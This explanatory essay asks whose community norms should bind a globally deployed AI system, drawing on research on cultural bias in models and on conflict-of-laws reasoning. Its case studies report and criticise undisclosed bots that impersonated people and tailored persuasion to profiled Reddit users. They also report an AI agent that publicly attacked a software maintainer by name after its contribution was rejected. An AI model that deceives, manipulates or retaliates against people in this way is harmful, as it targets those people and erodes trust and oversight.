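# Deciding which community's norms bind a globally deployed AI system

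## What it means for a community's norms to apply to an AI system

A globally deployed AI system is one model, or a family of closely related models, that people in many countries use through many products. Its users belong to nations, faiths, workplaces and online forums that disagree about acceptable conduct, so any answer it gives about conduct will suit some of those groups better than others. In practice, much of the choice between these groups' norms falls to the developer, the company that trains the model and sets the rules for all its uses. One such developer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026).

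The difficulty is clear when a 24-year-old woman asks a general-purpose assistant whether it is acceptable to take a job in another city against her parents' wishes, and tells it nothing else.

Many people would find it obvious that she is an adult and the decision is hers. Others would first want to know whether her parents depend on her income or care, whether a sibling lives nearby, and how relatives would treat the family if she left. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of how well assistants handle everyday requests in East and Southeast Asia, lists career choices that depend on family needs among a person's duties toward parents, alongside financial support and living arrangements.

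The assistant has none of these facts. It doesn't even know which country she lives in, which faith or community she belongs to, if any, or whether by "acceptable" she means lawful, allowed in her religion, or forgivable to her mother. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot starts without knowing who the user is, why they are writing, or even whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. They attribute the bland, corporate tone of many chatbots to this lack of context.

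Even a bland answer can favor one community's norms over another's. Suppose the assistant tells every user in her position to weigh her own happiness against her parents' feelings. This advice makes the daughter the judge and treats her parents' view as one consideration among several, which a community that gives parents the last word would reject. Telling her to stay unless her parents consent would side with that community against the others.

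There is some evidence that current models lean towards individualism. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two are close to the job case. In one, a student wants to leave a degree course that the parents took out loans to pay for. In the other, an eldest child has an offer of work abroad while ageing parents need support at home. Two other language models rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the questions were in English and stated no country, the average over all ten dilemmas was 4.23. Adding "I am from India" lowered it to 3.05.

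The comparison is flawed because the judging models' instructions named the user's country, so the judges may have rated similar advice differently when they expected an Indian user. The Nigerian figures suggest that this effect is small, at least for Nigeria, because the version with no country stated used the same English text as the American one and averaged 4.17 when the judges' instructions named Nigeria. No human raters from any of the countries took part, and ten dilemmas is a small set, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its exact size. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found a comparable lean by another method. When models had to choose among several options, each legitimate in some culture, they tended to pick the ones typical of Nordic and Germanic countries, though this may be partly because all the prompts were in English.

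One can defend the individualist answer on its merits because she is an adult, she is the one asking, and her parents are not in the conversation. That is a moral argument for favoring some communities' norms over others', and models' tendency to answer this way does not support it.

### Norms, sanctions and communities

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start by defining *conventions* as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because others did the same before them, such as saying "hello" when picking up the phone. They define a *sanction* as any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. It can be as severe as dismissal from a job or as mild as a reminder, and it need not reach the person concerned. If the young woman's aunts shake their heads over a cousin who moved away, she learns what they would think of her if she moved away too, even if the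 cousin never hears of it.

A *norm* exists when the sanctioning has become a convention among a large group of people, most of whom do not know one another. More formally, choosing *a* over *a′* in context *c* is normative when at least one such widely shared convention encourages *a* over *a′*, or discourages *a′* over *a*. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the link between sanctioning and norms with a 2014 study by Mathew and Boyd among the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. Participants heard stories about a warrior who had let his raiding party down and chose which penalties they would endorse, such as criticising him or not letting their daughter marry him. They endorsed penalties more often for a coward than for a man who merely lacked skill, because running away broke the norm and performing poorly did not.

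Because a norm needs a large group behind it, her parents' objection in the job case is not a norm in this sense, and neither is a house rule that only her family observes. Leibo and colleagues treat such things separately, as the product of one relationship's history. Disapproval would count if it reached beyond the household, so that neighbours and even strangers who share her background would think less of a daughter who left. An assistant is therefore wrong to assume that every parental veto is a cultural norm, or that every one is a private quarrel.

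A *community*, in the same account, is a stable group whose members share ways of preventing and settling conflict, above all a common sense of what is appropriate. Members need not agree on values. The definition fits nations and faiths as well as workplaces and moderated online forums. Most people belong to several communities at once.

*Explicit* norms are those people can put into words that the whole community shares, including laws and proverbs. *Implicit* norms are hard to put into words this way. For example, people who share a culture generally agree, case by case, on who is standing too close to a conversation partner, but give different answers when asked for the right distance. The job case may well involve both kinds of norm. "Honour your father and mother" is explicit. How long a daughter should wait before raising the subject again, or which tone turns a request into defiance,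 is implicit and would be hard to capture in a written rulebook for an AI system.

Norms also attach to roles. In this case, some norms govern what the daughter owes her parents, and others govern what an outsider may say to her about it. A community could hold that daughters should obey their parents and that strangers should not comment on family quarrels, in which case the assistant might give offence even by telling her to obey. Saying that a norm applies to an AI system therefore means, in the first place, that members of a community would approve or disapprove of how the system itself behaves. Leibo and colleagues compare an ordinary assistant to a merchant serving a customer, and so judge it by the norms that govern dealings between strangers. They treat companion chatbots separately because those build up a personal history with one user, as a friend does.

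### What the norms are, whether they bind, and who may decide

People arguing about whose norms an AI system should follow often conflate three questions: what the community's norms are, whether they bind the system in a given exchange, and who may decide whether they do.

A community's norms are a matter of fact, though often a hard one to establish. A good survey could show that most adults in the young woman's country expect grown children to follow their parents' wishes about work, but not that this expectation should govern the assistant's answer to her. She may have moved abroad years ago, or left the faith she grew up in, or typed her question into an app that a foreign employer runs for its staff. Lawyers face the same problem when they decide which jurisdiction applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes law as a guide for AI behaviour, notes that a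 system will have to determine which jurisdiction a decision falls under and then apply that jurisdiction's rules. Courts have rules for determining jurisdiction, but there are no such rules for deciding which community's informal norms apply.

Who has the right to decide is a separate question. Even if a developer had described her community's norms correctly and had good grounds to think they applied to her, people could still object to a foreign company making that decision for them. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people judge power exercised through AI by whether those who hold it use it rightfully, and legitimacy weakens when private actors exercise public-facing authority without authorization. The paper concludes that no single global design can win recognition everywhere, because each political community has its own institutions and ways of making reasons public.

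The political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" and "thick" morality bears on which norms might bind an AI system everywhere. Thin morality is the set of principles that people share across cultures, while thick morality is the detailed ethics of one particular culture. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, adopt the distinction but add that people cannot tell, using only their own culture's vocabulary, which of their convictions other cultures would also accept. A developer writing rules for the whole world has the same problem, and may mistake a thick principle, such as "adults choose their own careers", for a thin one.

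Some people doubt that the disagreement is permanent. Some work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, assumes that people would arrive at the same values given enough time, information and freedom from bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", for instance, would direct an AI by what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. On that view, choosing between communities' norms is a stopgap until someone works out the right answer. Leibo and colleagues decline to assume convergence in their 2025 essay, citing research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They ask instead how people who go on disagreeing can live together. The dispute matters less to the job case, because the assistant has to answer the young woman now, whether or not humanity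 would eventually converge.

### How norms get into a model

Several layers shape what a model does, and different people control them.

The deepest is the *training data*, the text from which a model learns to predict words. The developer picks the sources but did not write them, and the writers' norms come along with the text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this influence can persist after further training. The study tested ten leading reward models, which score candidate answers and so steer a chat model's later training. Each was built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and each scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement ("success", "skills") higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words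 about relationships ("love", "friends") lower. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and variants of "Love" for the Gemma version.

The team found the same split in the underlying models before any such training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Ranking single words is very different from advising a daughter, but the conflict between freedom and family ties is close to what divides her from her parents. A company that builds on somebody else's base model may inherit this kind of leaning without knowing it.

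*Post-training* comes next, when the developer teaches a text predictor how to behave, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then training it on human preferences between pairs of answers. Leibo and colleagues compare the raters to a jury, because the company selects and instructs them and can ask them to apply its rubric regardless of their own views.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step of post-training contributes to a model's values. They saved copies of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) throughout post-training and asked them 550 value-laden questions. On immigration, fine-tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca,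 a synthetic set of task instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Preference training on a standard dataset then had less effect, though one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. The researchers attributed the smaller effect to preferred and rejected answers that expressed much the same values, and when they built preference data with a clear contrast in values, this step did reshape the models. The relative effects of these steps may differ in commercial assistants, which run on far larger models, but whoever picks the example conversations probably has a large influence on a model's values, even if they picked them for some other reason.

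The remaining layers act while the model is in use. An *operator*, a business, public body or group that builds a product on the model, writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. With different system prompts, a careers service and a religious counselling line could use the same model and give the young woman quite different answers to her question. She controls the last layer, her own instructions. She can mention where she is from, or ask how her grandparents would see the matter. In Jeripity Venkata's test, a single sentence of that sort was associated with a drop of more than a point on a five-point scale, without any retraining. But she has to think to write it, and the assistant can do little to check it. Developers also limit what operators and users can change, and some publish the rules they apply.

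Proposals for handling the disagreement differ mainly in which of these layers they use and who controls it. *Community customization* lets a community, or the operator that serves it, set the norms for the version its members use. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing a model to represent or adapt to the differing values of several groups. Under *developer defaults*, the company that trains the model decides how it behaves when nothing in the exchange points to a particular community, as with the young woman's one-line message.

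## Deciding which communities have a claim and whose comes first

The first step in deciding whose norms a model should follow is to identify which communities have a claim. A community has a claim when there is a good reason for the system to follow its norms, even if another community has a better one. The usual reasons are the user's location, the groups the user belongs to, the rules of the venue where the system acts, the user's own choice, the effects on other people, and the developer's responsibility for its product.

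### Grounds for a claim

People who live in one territory have to get along, and they usually share courts, officials and customs that help them do so. A border is also easier to locate than the edge of a culture. But territory is a much better guide to law than to manners. The young woman who asked about taking a job in another city may live in Toronto, while her family and most of her friends get their expectations from Kerala. If the AI system went by territory, it would answer her according to the customs of the majority there, which may matter little to anyone she knows.

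Membership is a better ground in her case. She is the one who will face disapproval if she goes against her community's norms, so advice that ignores them is a poor guide to her situation. But membership doesn't justify a community's claim over people who have left it or never agreed to join. If an assistant guesses her faith from her surname and advises her by that faith's rules, it subjects her to an authority she may have rejected.

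A venue is wherever the system acts, such as a forum, a workplace tool or a software project. Its rules have a claim because newcomers can usually read them before joining and can leave if they object, and because everyone else there relies on them. That argument is weaker when leaving is hard. Suppose an employer instructs the AI assistant its staff use never to discuss pay, and an employee asks it whether the company is underpaying her. She can't easily change jobs, and the rule benefits the employer but disadvantages her.

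Following the user's own choice of community spares the system some guesswork and respects the person who will live with the answer. People already make such choices online. Leibo and colleagues point to users who left large social networks for smaller ones with norms closer to their own. But a choice binds only the person who makes it. The assistant can advise the young woman by strict Catholic standards if she asks for that, but her choice doesn't settle whether it should help her scold her sister, who never chose those standards.

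Perhaps, then, whoever bears the consequences should have a say. In their 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues accept that groups can legitimately assert their norms against outsiders, as when indigenous communities try to make outside developers negotiate within traditional land tenure. A harder example of theirs is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, where the norm burdens a couple who don't share it. This ground for a claim is very broad, since nearly every choice affects somebody. The young woman's parents will lose her company and perhaps her income, and the neighbours may be scandalised. If any effect were enough, all of them would have a claim over her career. Some effects have to count for more than others, as a building on someone's land might count for more than annoyance at how a stranger lives, but communities disagree about that ranking too.

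Finally, the developer is responsible for a product that it built and can change. Leibo and colleagues add that people may take a chatbot's words as the company's own, which gives the company a motive to set stricter standards than a social network sets for its users. They compare these standards to the guidelines a corporation gives employees who represent it in public. This is a good reason for a company to refuse to take part in something, but a much weaker reason for it to decide how a family should treat a daughter's career.

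### How courts choose between legal systems

Courts have long used a method called conflict of laws, or private international law, to handle disputes that touch more than one legal system. A court first classifies the issue, for example as one of contract, injury or inheritance. It then looks for the connecting factor that its own rules attach to that kind of issue, such as the place of an accident or the country where a person lives. The court applies the rule of the legal system that this factor identifies, unless the result would violate its own country's basic public policy.

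In the European Union, the Rome I Regulation lets the parties to most contracts choose the governing law, but a consumer generally keeps the mandatory protections of the country where they live. For most injuries, the Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, unless both parties live in the same country, in which case that country's law applies.

*Babcock v. Jackson*, which New York's highest court decided in 1963, shows that different issues in one accident can fall under different legal systems, so the outcome can depend on how a court classifies the issue. Georgia Babcock and the Jacksons, all from Rochester, New York, drove to Ontario for a weekend, where Mr Jackson crashed and Babcock was seriously injured. Ontario law at the time barred a guest in a car from suing the driver, but New York law did not. Under the older approach, the law of the place where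 the accident happened would have applied, and Babcock would have lost. The court instead asked which place had the strongest concern with the particular issue. Ontario had very little to do with whether a New York guest could recover from a New York driver insured in New York. The judges added that if the issue had been whether Jackson drove carefully enough, Ontario's rules of the road would usually have governed.

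The public-policy exception is narrow. Rome I reserves it for foreign rules whose application would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's country. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote in 1918 that courts should not treat a foreign solution as wrong merely because their own country handles the problem differently.

Two parts of this method carry over well to informal norms. The first is splitting an exchange by issue. In the job question, territory is the natural connecting factor for whether the law lets the young woman move, and membership is the natural one for what she owes her parents. The manners of an outsider who advises her depend on the setting in which they talk. The second part is the narrow exception. A developer that adopted it would reject a community's norm only if the norm offended something basic, not just because the developer's staff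 found it old-fashioned.

Other parts of this method transfer poorly to AI systems. A court can look up statutes and judgments, but many community norms are implicit, and people belong to several communities at once with no register of their memberships. The court is also not neutral, because it applies its own country's public policy and its own country's rules for choosing which law applies. The developer is the nearest equivalent to that court for an AI system, so copying the whole method would make one company's idea of basic decency the limit on everyone else's norms.

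Courts also have to rule for one side, which an assistant often doesn't. It can tell the young woman how her parents' community is likely to see the move and how others would, and leave the decision to her. A system has much less room to avoid choosing when it acts, because it must, for example, either post a comment on a forum or not.

### Finding out which authority a group obeys

A judge rarely has to ask who makes the law in Ontario, but it can be hard to tell who has authority in an informal group, where people may follow someone other than the person with the official title.

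In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language-model agent could work this out. They start from a theory by Gillian Hadfield, one of the team, and Barry Weingast, in which a *classification institution*, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, labels conduct as punishable or not so that ordinary members know what to criticise. A group needs this because many schemes of punishment could sustain cooperation, and its members have to settle on the same one. In the paper's formal version, disapproval changes a player's payoff from *u* to *u′* = *u* − *v*, where *v* is what the player loses through other people's sanctions. Sanctions sustain cooperation when breaking the rule would benefit a player under *u* but harm them under *u′*. The institution keeps members coordinated if none of them gains by judging others by a private standard while everyone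 else uses the institution's.

In the experiment, agents in a simulated village could harvest five kinds of fruit. The researchers told them that the community did better if everyone picked the same kind, but did not model this benefit. At the start of each step, one or more "chieftains" announced which fruit to pick. The other villagers followed fixed rules about what to harvest and whom to criticise. A newcomer running on GPT-4 then joined them, and its only instruction was to "be a good citizen". A newcomer with the normative module considered, for each possible action, whether the community would criticise it and whether a given chieftain would. A learning rule then gave more weight to the chieftains whose judgments matched the community's. A baseline newcomer did not have the module.

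In the first test, a single chieftain called for one fruit while the villagers picked another and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one villager, the newcomer with the module still tended to follow the chieftain. With five, it almost stopped obeying, while the baseline newcomer still obeyed much of the time. In the second test, there were several chieftains, and the villagers obeyed only one, who called for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every set-up. The baseline often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

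The team ran each set-up only three times, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the baseline's failures are weak evidence of how an agent would do today. The result about authority is more durable. In one printed exchange, a chieftain named Ophilia urges the "valued citizens" to harvest apples for the community's prosperity. The villagers reply that the elders taught them to diversify, and all pick bananas. Ophilia has the title and makes the announcements, but she has no authority in that village. Authority is a social fact in the sense that an agent can discover who has it by watching what people do and what they criticise.

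The newcomer learned whom to follow in order to avoid criticism, but this does not show that the authority deserves obedience. The same procedure would lead it to follow a chieftain whom the villagers obeyed out of fear. The design also included only one village, with at most one real authority. When two communities have competing claims, each may have an authority that its own members follow, and watching those members will not show which should prevail.

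### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested there how persuasive AI could be, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that they deployed dozens of bots. The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A separate model used the posting history of the people they answered to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bots could tailor their arguments to each person.

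The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Its moderators pointed out in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that Reddit requires users to follow both the site's rules and those of each forum they take part in. One moderator argued in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the invented identities also broke Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation.

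The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule. They said that the topic was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. In effect, they were relying on research norms, which sometimes permit deception when the knowledge is valuable and the risk is low.

But those norms, as the university's ethics committee applied them, did not support the experiment. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and recommended telling participants as much as possible and complying fully with Reddit's rules. Lawyers speak of a false conflict when two legal systems that seem to compete would lead to the same result, and this case comes close to one. The moderators also reported that the researchers had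 switched from the arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. The study's link to the university is also disputed. The researchers' notice to the moderators cited the university's approval, but the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards.

The forum's rule should have come first. The comments appeared in the forum, the rule was explicit, and members relied on it when they replied to what they thought was a person's experience. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people stopped trusting that they were talking to humans. Also, if the importance of research could justify breaking other people's rules, researchers could exempt themselves whenever they rated their own work highly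 enough.

Breaking a venue's rules is easier to defend in some cases, such as an undercover test of whether a housing site discriminates against some applicants. That test targets the people who run the site, who would be very unlikely to consent to being exposed. On r/changemyview the subjects were ordinary members, and the moderators had a record of helping researchers who asked first. The moderators mentioned that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, but this is a weaker argument than they suggest, because old posts can't show whether a live author would change their mind. They also said they would have refused the Zurich study, but expecting a refusal doesn't excuse researchers from asking.

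The researchers later apologised. The ethics committee had given the principal investigator a formal warning, though it still thought the insights were important and the risks minimal. It intends to coordinate with online communities before future experiments on their platforms, which concedes much of what the moderators wanted.

### The contribution that matplotlib rejected

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was meant for new human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and linked to it in the project's discussion with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounted.

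The agent was appealing to a norm that many programmers hold. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent argued under its account name, crabby-rathbun, that open source should care about the quality of code and not about who contributes it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog and not to the full discussion. So the dispute can look like a conflict between the norm of a large, loose community and the rule of a small one inside it.

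The two hardly conflict, because a project can judge code on its merits and still set a few exercises aside for learners. Matplotlib's general policy required a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers some of the reviewing. This task was also meant as a first lesson for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The agent's argument also failed by its own standard, because the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth having. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars bots and agents from opening requests or commenting at all, though the wording may have been different in February.

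The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, described the project as a kind of social experiment and had told the agent to answer comments on its own. The agent's personality file included "Don't stand down" and an instruction always to support free speech and the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when either line was added. It is also not known whether those lines caused the attack. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

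If the free-speech line did play a part, the system went wrong by skipping the step of classifying the issue. The First Amendment limits how American government bodies may restrict speech. It doesn't give anyone a right to have volunteers accept their code, so even a wholehearted supporter of it had no reason to object when Shambaugh closed the request.

The agent made its request within the project, so the project's rules should have decided the outcome. But it published the blog post on its own site, where matplotlib's rules have at most an indirect claim. The better objection to the post is its effect on Shambaugh, whom it publicly accused of prejudice. In a later apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent conceded that maintainers have good reasons for setting boundaries and that the post had been personal and unfair. The apology may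 not mean much for its future conduct, since Willison noted that the agent still seemed to be "running riot" across other projects.

The developers were not in a good position to step in either. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

### Writing to someone in another community

A far more common task is helping one person write to another. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to tell a supplier abroad that his latest designs are not good enough. People in her firm regard bluntness as honesty, while people in his criticise indirectly and take care to save face. Leibo and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why a system that knows only one society's norms will seem rude in another.

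While the manager is only asking for information, the assistant can be as blunt as she likes. Once it is writing a letter to someone else for her, her preference is no longer enough. Leibo and colleagues hold in their 2024 theory that no individual alone can change what is appropriate between strangers. On this view, the letter is not purely a matter of her taste, but the theory doesn't settle which group's norms the assistant should use when the sender and the recipient belong to different ones.

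It helps to consider the letter's substance and tone separately. She decides the substance, and a draft so gentle that the supplier thinks she has accepted the designs would fail her. The supplier's norms have the better claim on tone, because he is the one who might find the letter rude. The two may also share trade conventions that suit both better than either firm's habits.

The recipient's claim has limits. If people in his firm expected a woman to leave such messages to a male colleague, the manager could rightly refuse, and the assistant should not quietly change the signature to please him. The letter goes out in her name, so the assistant should tell her how a blunt version is likely to come across and let her decide. The assistant may also be wrong about him, particularly if it knows only which country he works in. If she has dealt with him for ten years, her sense of what he will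 tolerate is more reliable than any general account of his culture. The same is true of the young woman's knowledge of her parents if she asks for help with a letter to them.

### Rival orders of precedence

A fixed order of precedence is unlikely to suit every conflict between good claims. Putting territory first, for example, is predictable and suits questions of law, but it helps little with a forum whose members live in different countries, or an agent whose operator nobody has publicly located. It also leaves minorities under the majority's customs. Separately, human rights limit what national law may demand.

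Putting the venue's norms first gives the right answer on r/changemyview and on matplotlib's decision to close the request. But it would let the employer stop its assistant from discussing pay with an underpaid employee, and it gives little guidance on a letter between two firms.

A ranking that puts the user first suits advice about the user's own life. But in both disputes the users, who were the researchers and the agent's operator, broke the rules. They had chosen what they wanted from their models, and the people who objected were not part of the conversation. A ranking that puts the people affected first would have protected the forum's members and Shambaugh, but it would also have given the young woman's parents a claim over her career.

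Developers usually rank their own rules first. OpenAI's chain of command, for example, puts the company's rules above operators' instructions, and operators' instructions above users' requests. A ranking is needed to settle who may give the model orders, but this one leaves out forum moderators and software maintainers. Their norms count only to the extent that the company, an operator or a user tells the model to follow them.

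In their 2025 essay, Leibo and colleagues reject a single chain and propose *polycentric governance*, in which users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters and have defined but overlapping roles. This is closer to how people already live, and it leaves room for communities such as a forum or a software project. The overlap is the weak point, because Reddit's moderators and a university's ethics committee, for example, both have legitimate authority, and someone still has to say which of them decides whether an experiment may run.

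Deciding issue by issue, as the courts do, handles these cases better than any fixed ranking. A venue's published rules would govern acts inside it, the user's norms would govern advice about the user's own life, and the recipient's norms would largely govern the tone of a letter. The law and a narrow set of refusals would limit all three. The weakness of this approach is that how an issue is classified can decide the outcome. If the young woman's move is a question about her career, the choice is hers. Her parents' community may see it as a question about family duty, so an assistant that treats it as a career question has already sided with her.

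## Working out the setting and community from what the system can see

Before a system can apply a forum's rules or a user's own norms, it has to work out that it is in a forum, or who the user is. Unlike a court, which can call witnesses on such questions, an AI system usually has only a system prompt, the conversation and perhaps some account data, any of which can point to the wrong community.

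### The operator, the product and the audience

The operator's instructions are usually the best evidence of the setting, because the operator built the product and knows what it is for. If the operator writes in the system prompt that the assistant serves a Catholic family advice line, the young woman asking about the job has probably come for Catholic advice. Relying on the prompt intrudes little on her privacy because it describes the service rather than her, although using some services, such as one for recovering gamblers, does reveal something about a person. The instructions mislead when the operator has the wrong customers in mind. A bank in Dubai might write its prompt for Emiratis, even though most of the city's residents come from abroad.

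Even when a system has no instructions, the type of product narrows down which norms apply. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a comedy-writing app, where opening the app shows that the user wants comedy. They suggest that a market with many specialised apps might make private data unnecessary, because users would sort themselves into groups with similar norms. They acknowledge that this works best when switching between apps is easy. It probably also works better for identifying activities than cultures. Opening a careers app in Lagos or Oslo shows that someone wants career advice, but not how much say their parents have in their career.

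The likely audience matters because other people may read or hear what the system produces. A user who asks for a joke may paste it into a group chat with colleagues, and a child may be using a parent's tablet. To identify the audience without asking, a system would have to collect information about people who are not in the conversation and have not consented. Asking the user where the text is going is usually simpler and less intrusive.

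### Location, account details and memory

A device's internet address usually reveals which country it is in. It misleads when someone is travelling or routes their connection through another country, and it doesn't show which norms a migrant grew up with or still follows. The privacy risk grows with precision, because millions of people share a country but a street address can reveal a visit to a clinic or a mosque.

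A user's location and language can also suggest different communities. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers and varied the two separately. A question in Turkish from Istanbul produced Turkish products. The same question from Berlin produced mostly German ones, still described in Turkish, which is what a Turkish speaker who pays German taxes needs. But a question in English from Tallinn produced no Estonian product in six runs, even though ChatGPT mentioned in two of them that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian tax rules favoured local software. Six runs per combination is very few. For project management software, ChatGPT named no local product in any language.

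Account details include a name, an age, a phone number and a billing country. The billing country may be years out of date after a move, and families often share one account. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models made significant assumptions about a user's culture from the name alone. A name can come from a marriage, an adoption or a grandfather who emigrated, so it may not reflect the user's own culture. Most people also give their name to open an account, not to get advice suited to their supposed ancestry.

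Memory of past exchanges can reveal much more. If the young woman mentioned last month that her father is ill, the assistant can take this into account without asking. But mistakes in memory last. Suppose her brother borrows her account to ask about fasting rules for an essay, and the system records that she is religious. The answers she gets later may change without her finding out why. Memory also intrudes most on privacy, because it combines facts from parts of her life that she may have kept separate.

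What users say about themselves is better evidence of membership, and they decide how much to disclose. But a user who says "my family is Hindu" may not be Hindu herself. "I am from India" is even less specific, though in Jeripity Venkata's test that one sentence was associated with a large shift towards collectivist advice. Users can also lie. If the question concerns only their own life, they mostly harm themselves, but a system should be more careful when someone cites their community's norms to get help with something that affects others.

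### From clues to answers

Models often pick up clues about a user's background without using them. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations in which a user from one of ten countries drops hints, such as buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is, which a good answer would give in the units of the user's country. The models named the right country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they chose the right units much less often. Telling them to work out the user's background first largely closed the gap for the bigger models. Without hints, the models mostly declined to guess a country, but when they did guess, they guessed the United States most often.

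Units of measurement are an easy case because a country has an official standard. Norms vary much more within a country, so a system told to infer the user's background first might well replace a generic answer with a stereotype.

There is also evidence that models respond more to how a user's identity is signalled than to the identity itself. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was a Black or white American through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. They chose questions whose answers should not depend on race, and measured how much each answer differed from the one the model gave without the signal.

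If the models were responding to race, different signals of the same race should have shifted their answers in similar ways, but the correlation between those shifts averaged only 0.66. For signals of the same type that suggested different races, the correlation was 0.98, so adding a first name had much the same effect whichever race it suggested. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users and others disfavoured them. The other two models were small, and the study covered only the United States, but a system that reacts this inconsistently is not adapting to a community.

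### How the language of a question changes the answer

Every message is written in some language, so a system can use the language as a signal without intruding further on the user's privacy. It shows what the user can read and write, but it is weak evidence of where they live or what they believe. People in dozens of countries speak English, Spanish or Arabic, and many people write in a second language because they use it at work. Models' answers still change with the language, often when no one decided that they should.

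In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) translated 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum into twelve other languages. Eight models then had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. They chose confrontation for 34.1% of the English questions and 28.8% of the translated ones. A young woman who asks in Korean whether to defy her parents may therefore get somewhat less confrontational advice than one who asks in English, even if they live in the same neighborhood. Because the questions came from an English-language forum and no Korean speakers judged the answers, it is unclear whether this advice suits Koreans better.

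The study also tested a shortcut an operator might try: keeping everything in English and telling the model to answer as a native speaker of the other language. This produced confrontation 32.3% of the time, closer to the English figure. An operator who chooses between the two methods for convenience therefore also changes the advice.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its moral judgments. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately set the language they had to explain their reasoning in. The reasoning language accounted for roughly twice as much variation in the judgments as the language of the dilemma. A developer who makes a model reason in English to save money could therefore unintentionally change the moral advice it gives Chinese speakers.

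On practical questions, the same habit can give people the wrong country's rules. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), Wang and Suresh asked seven American and Chinese models 60 short questions about matters such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of replies to English questions assumed American rules, and 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions assumed China's. Without that instruction, replies to English questions often stayed general or compared countries. A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese could get an answer about Chinese benefits that she can't claim.

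### State-influenced text in the training data

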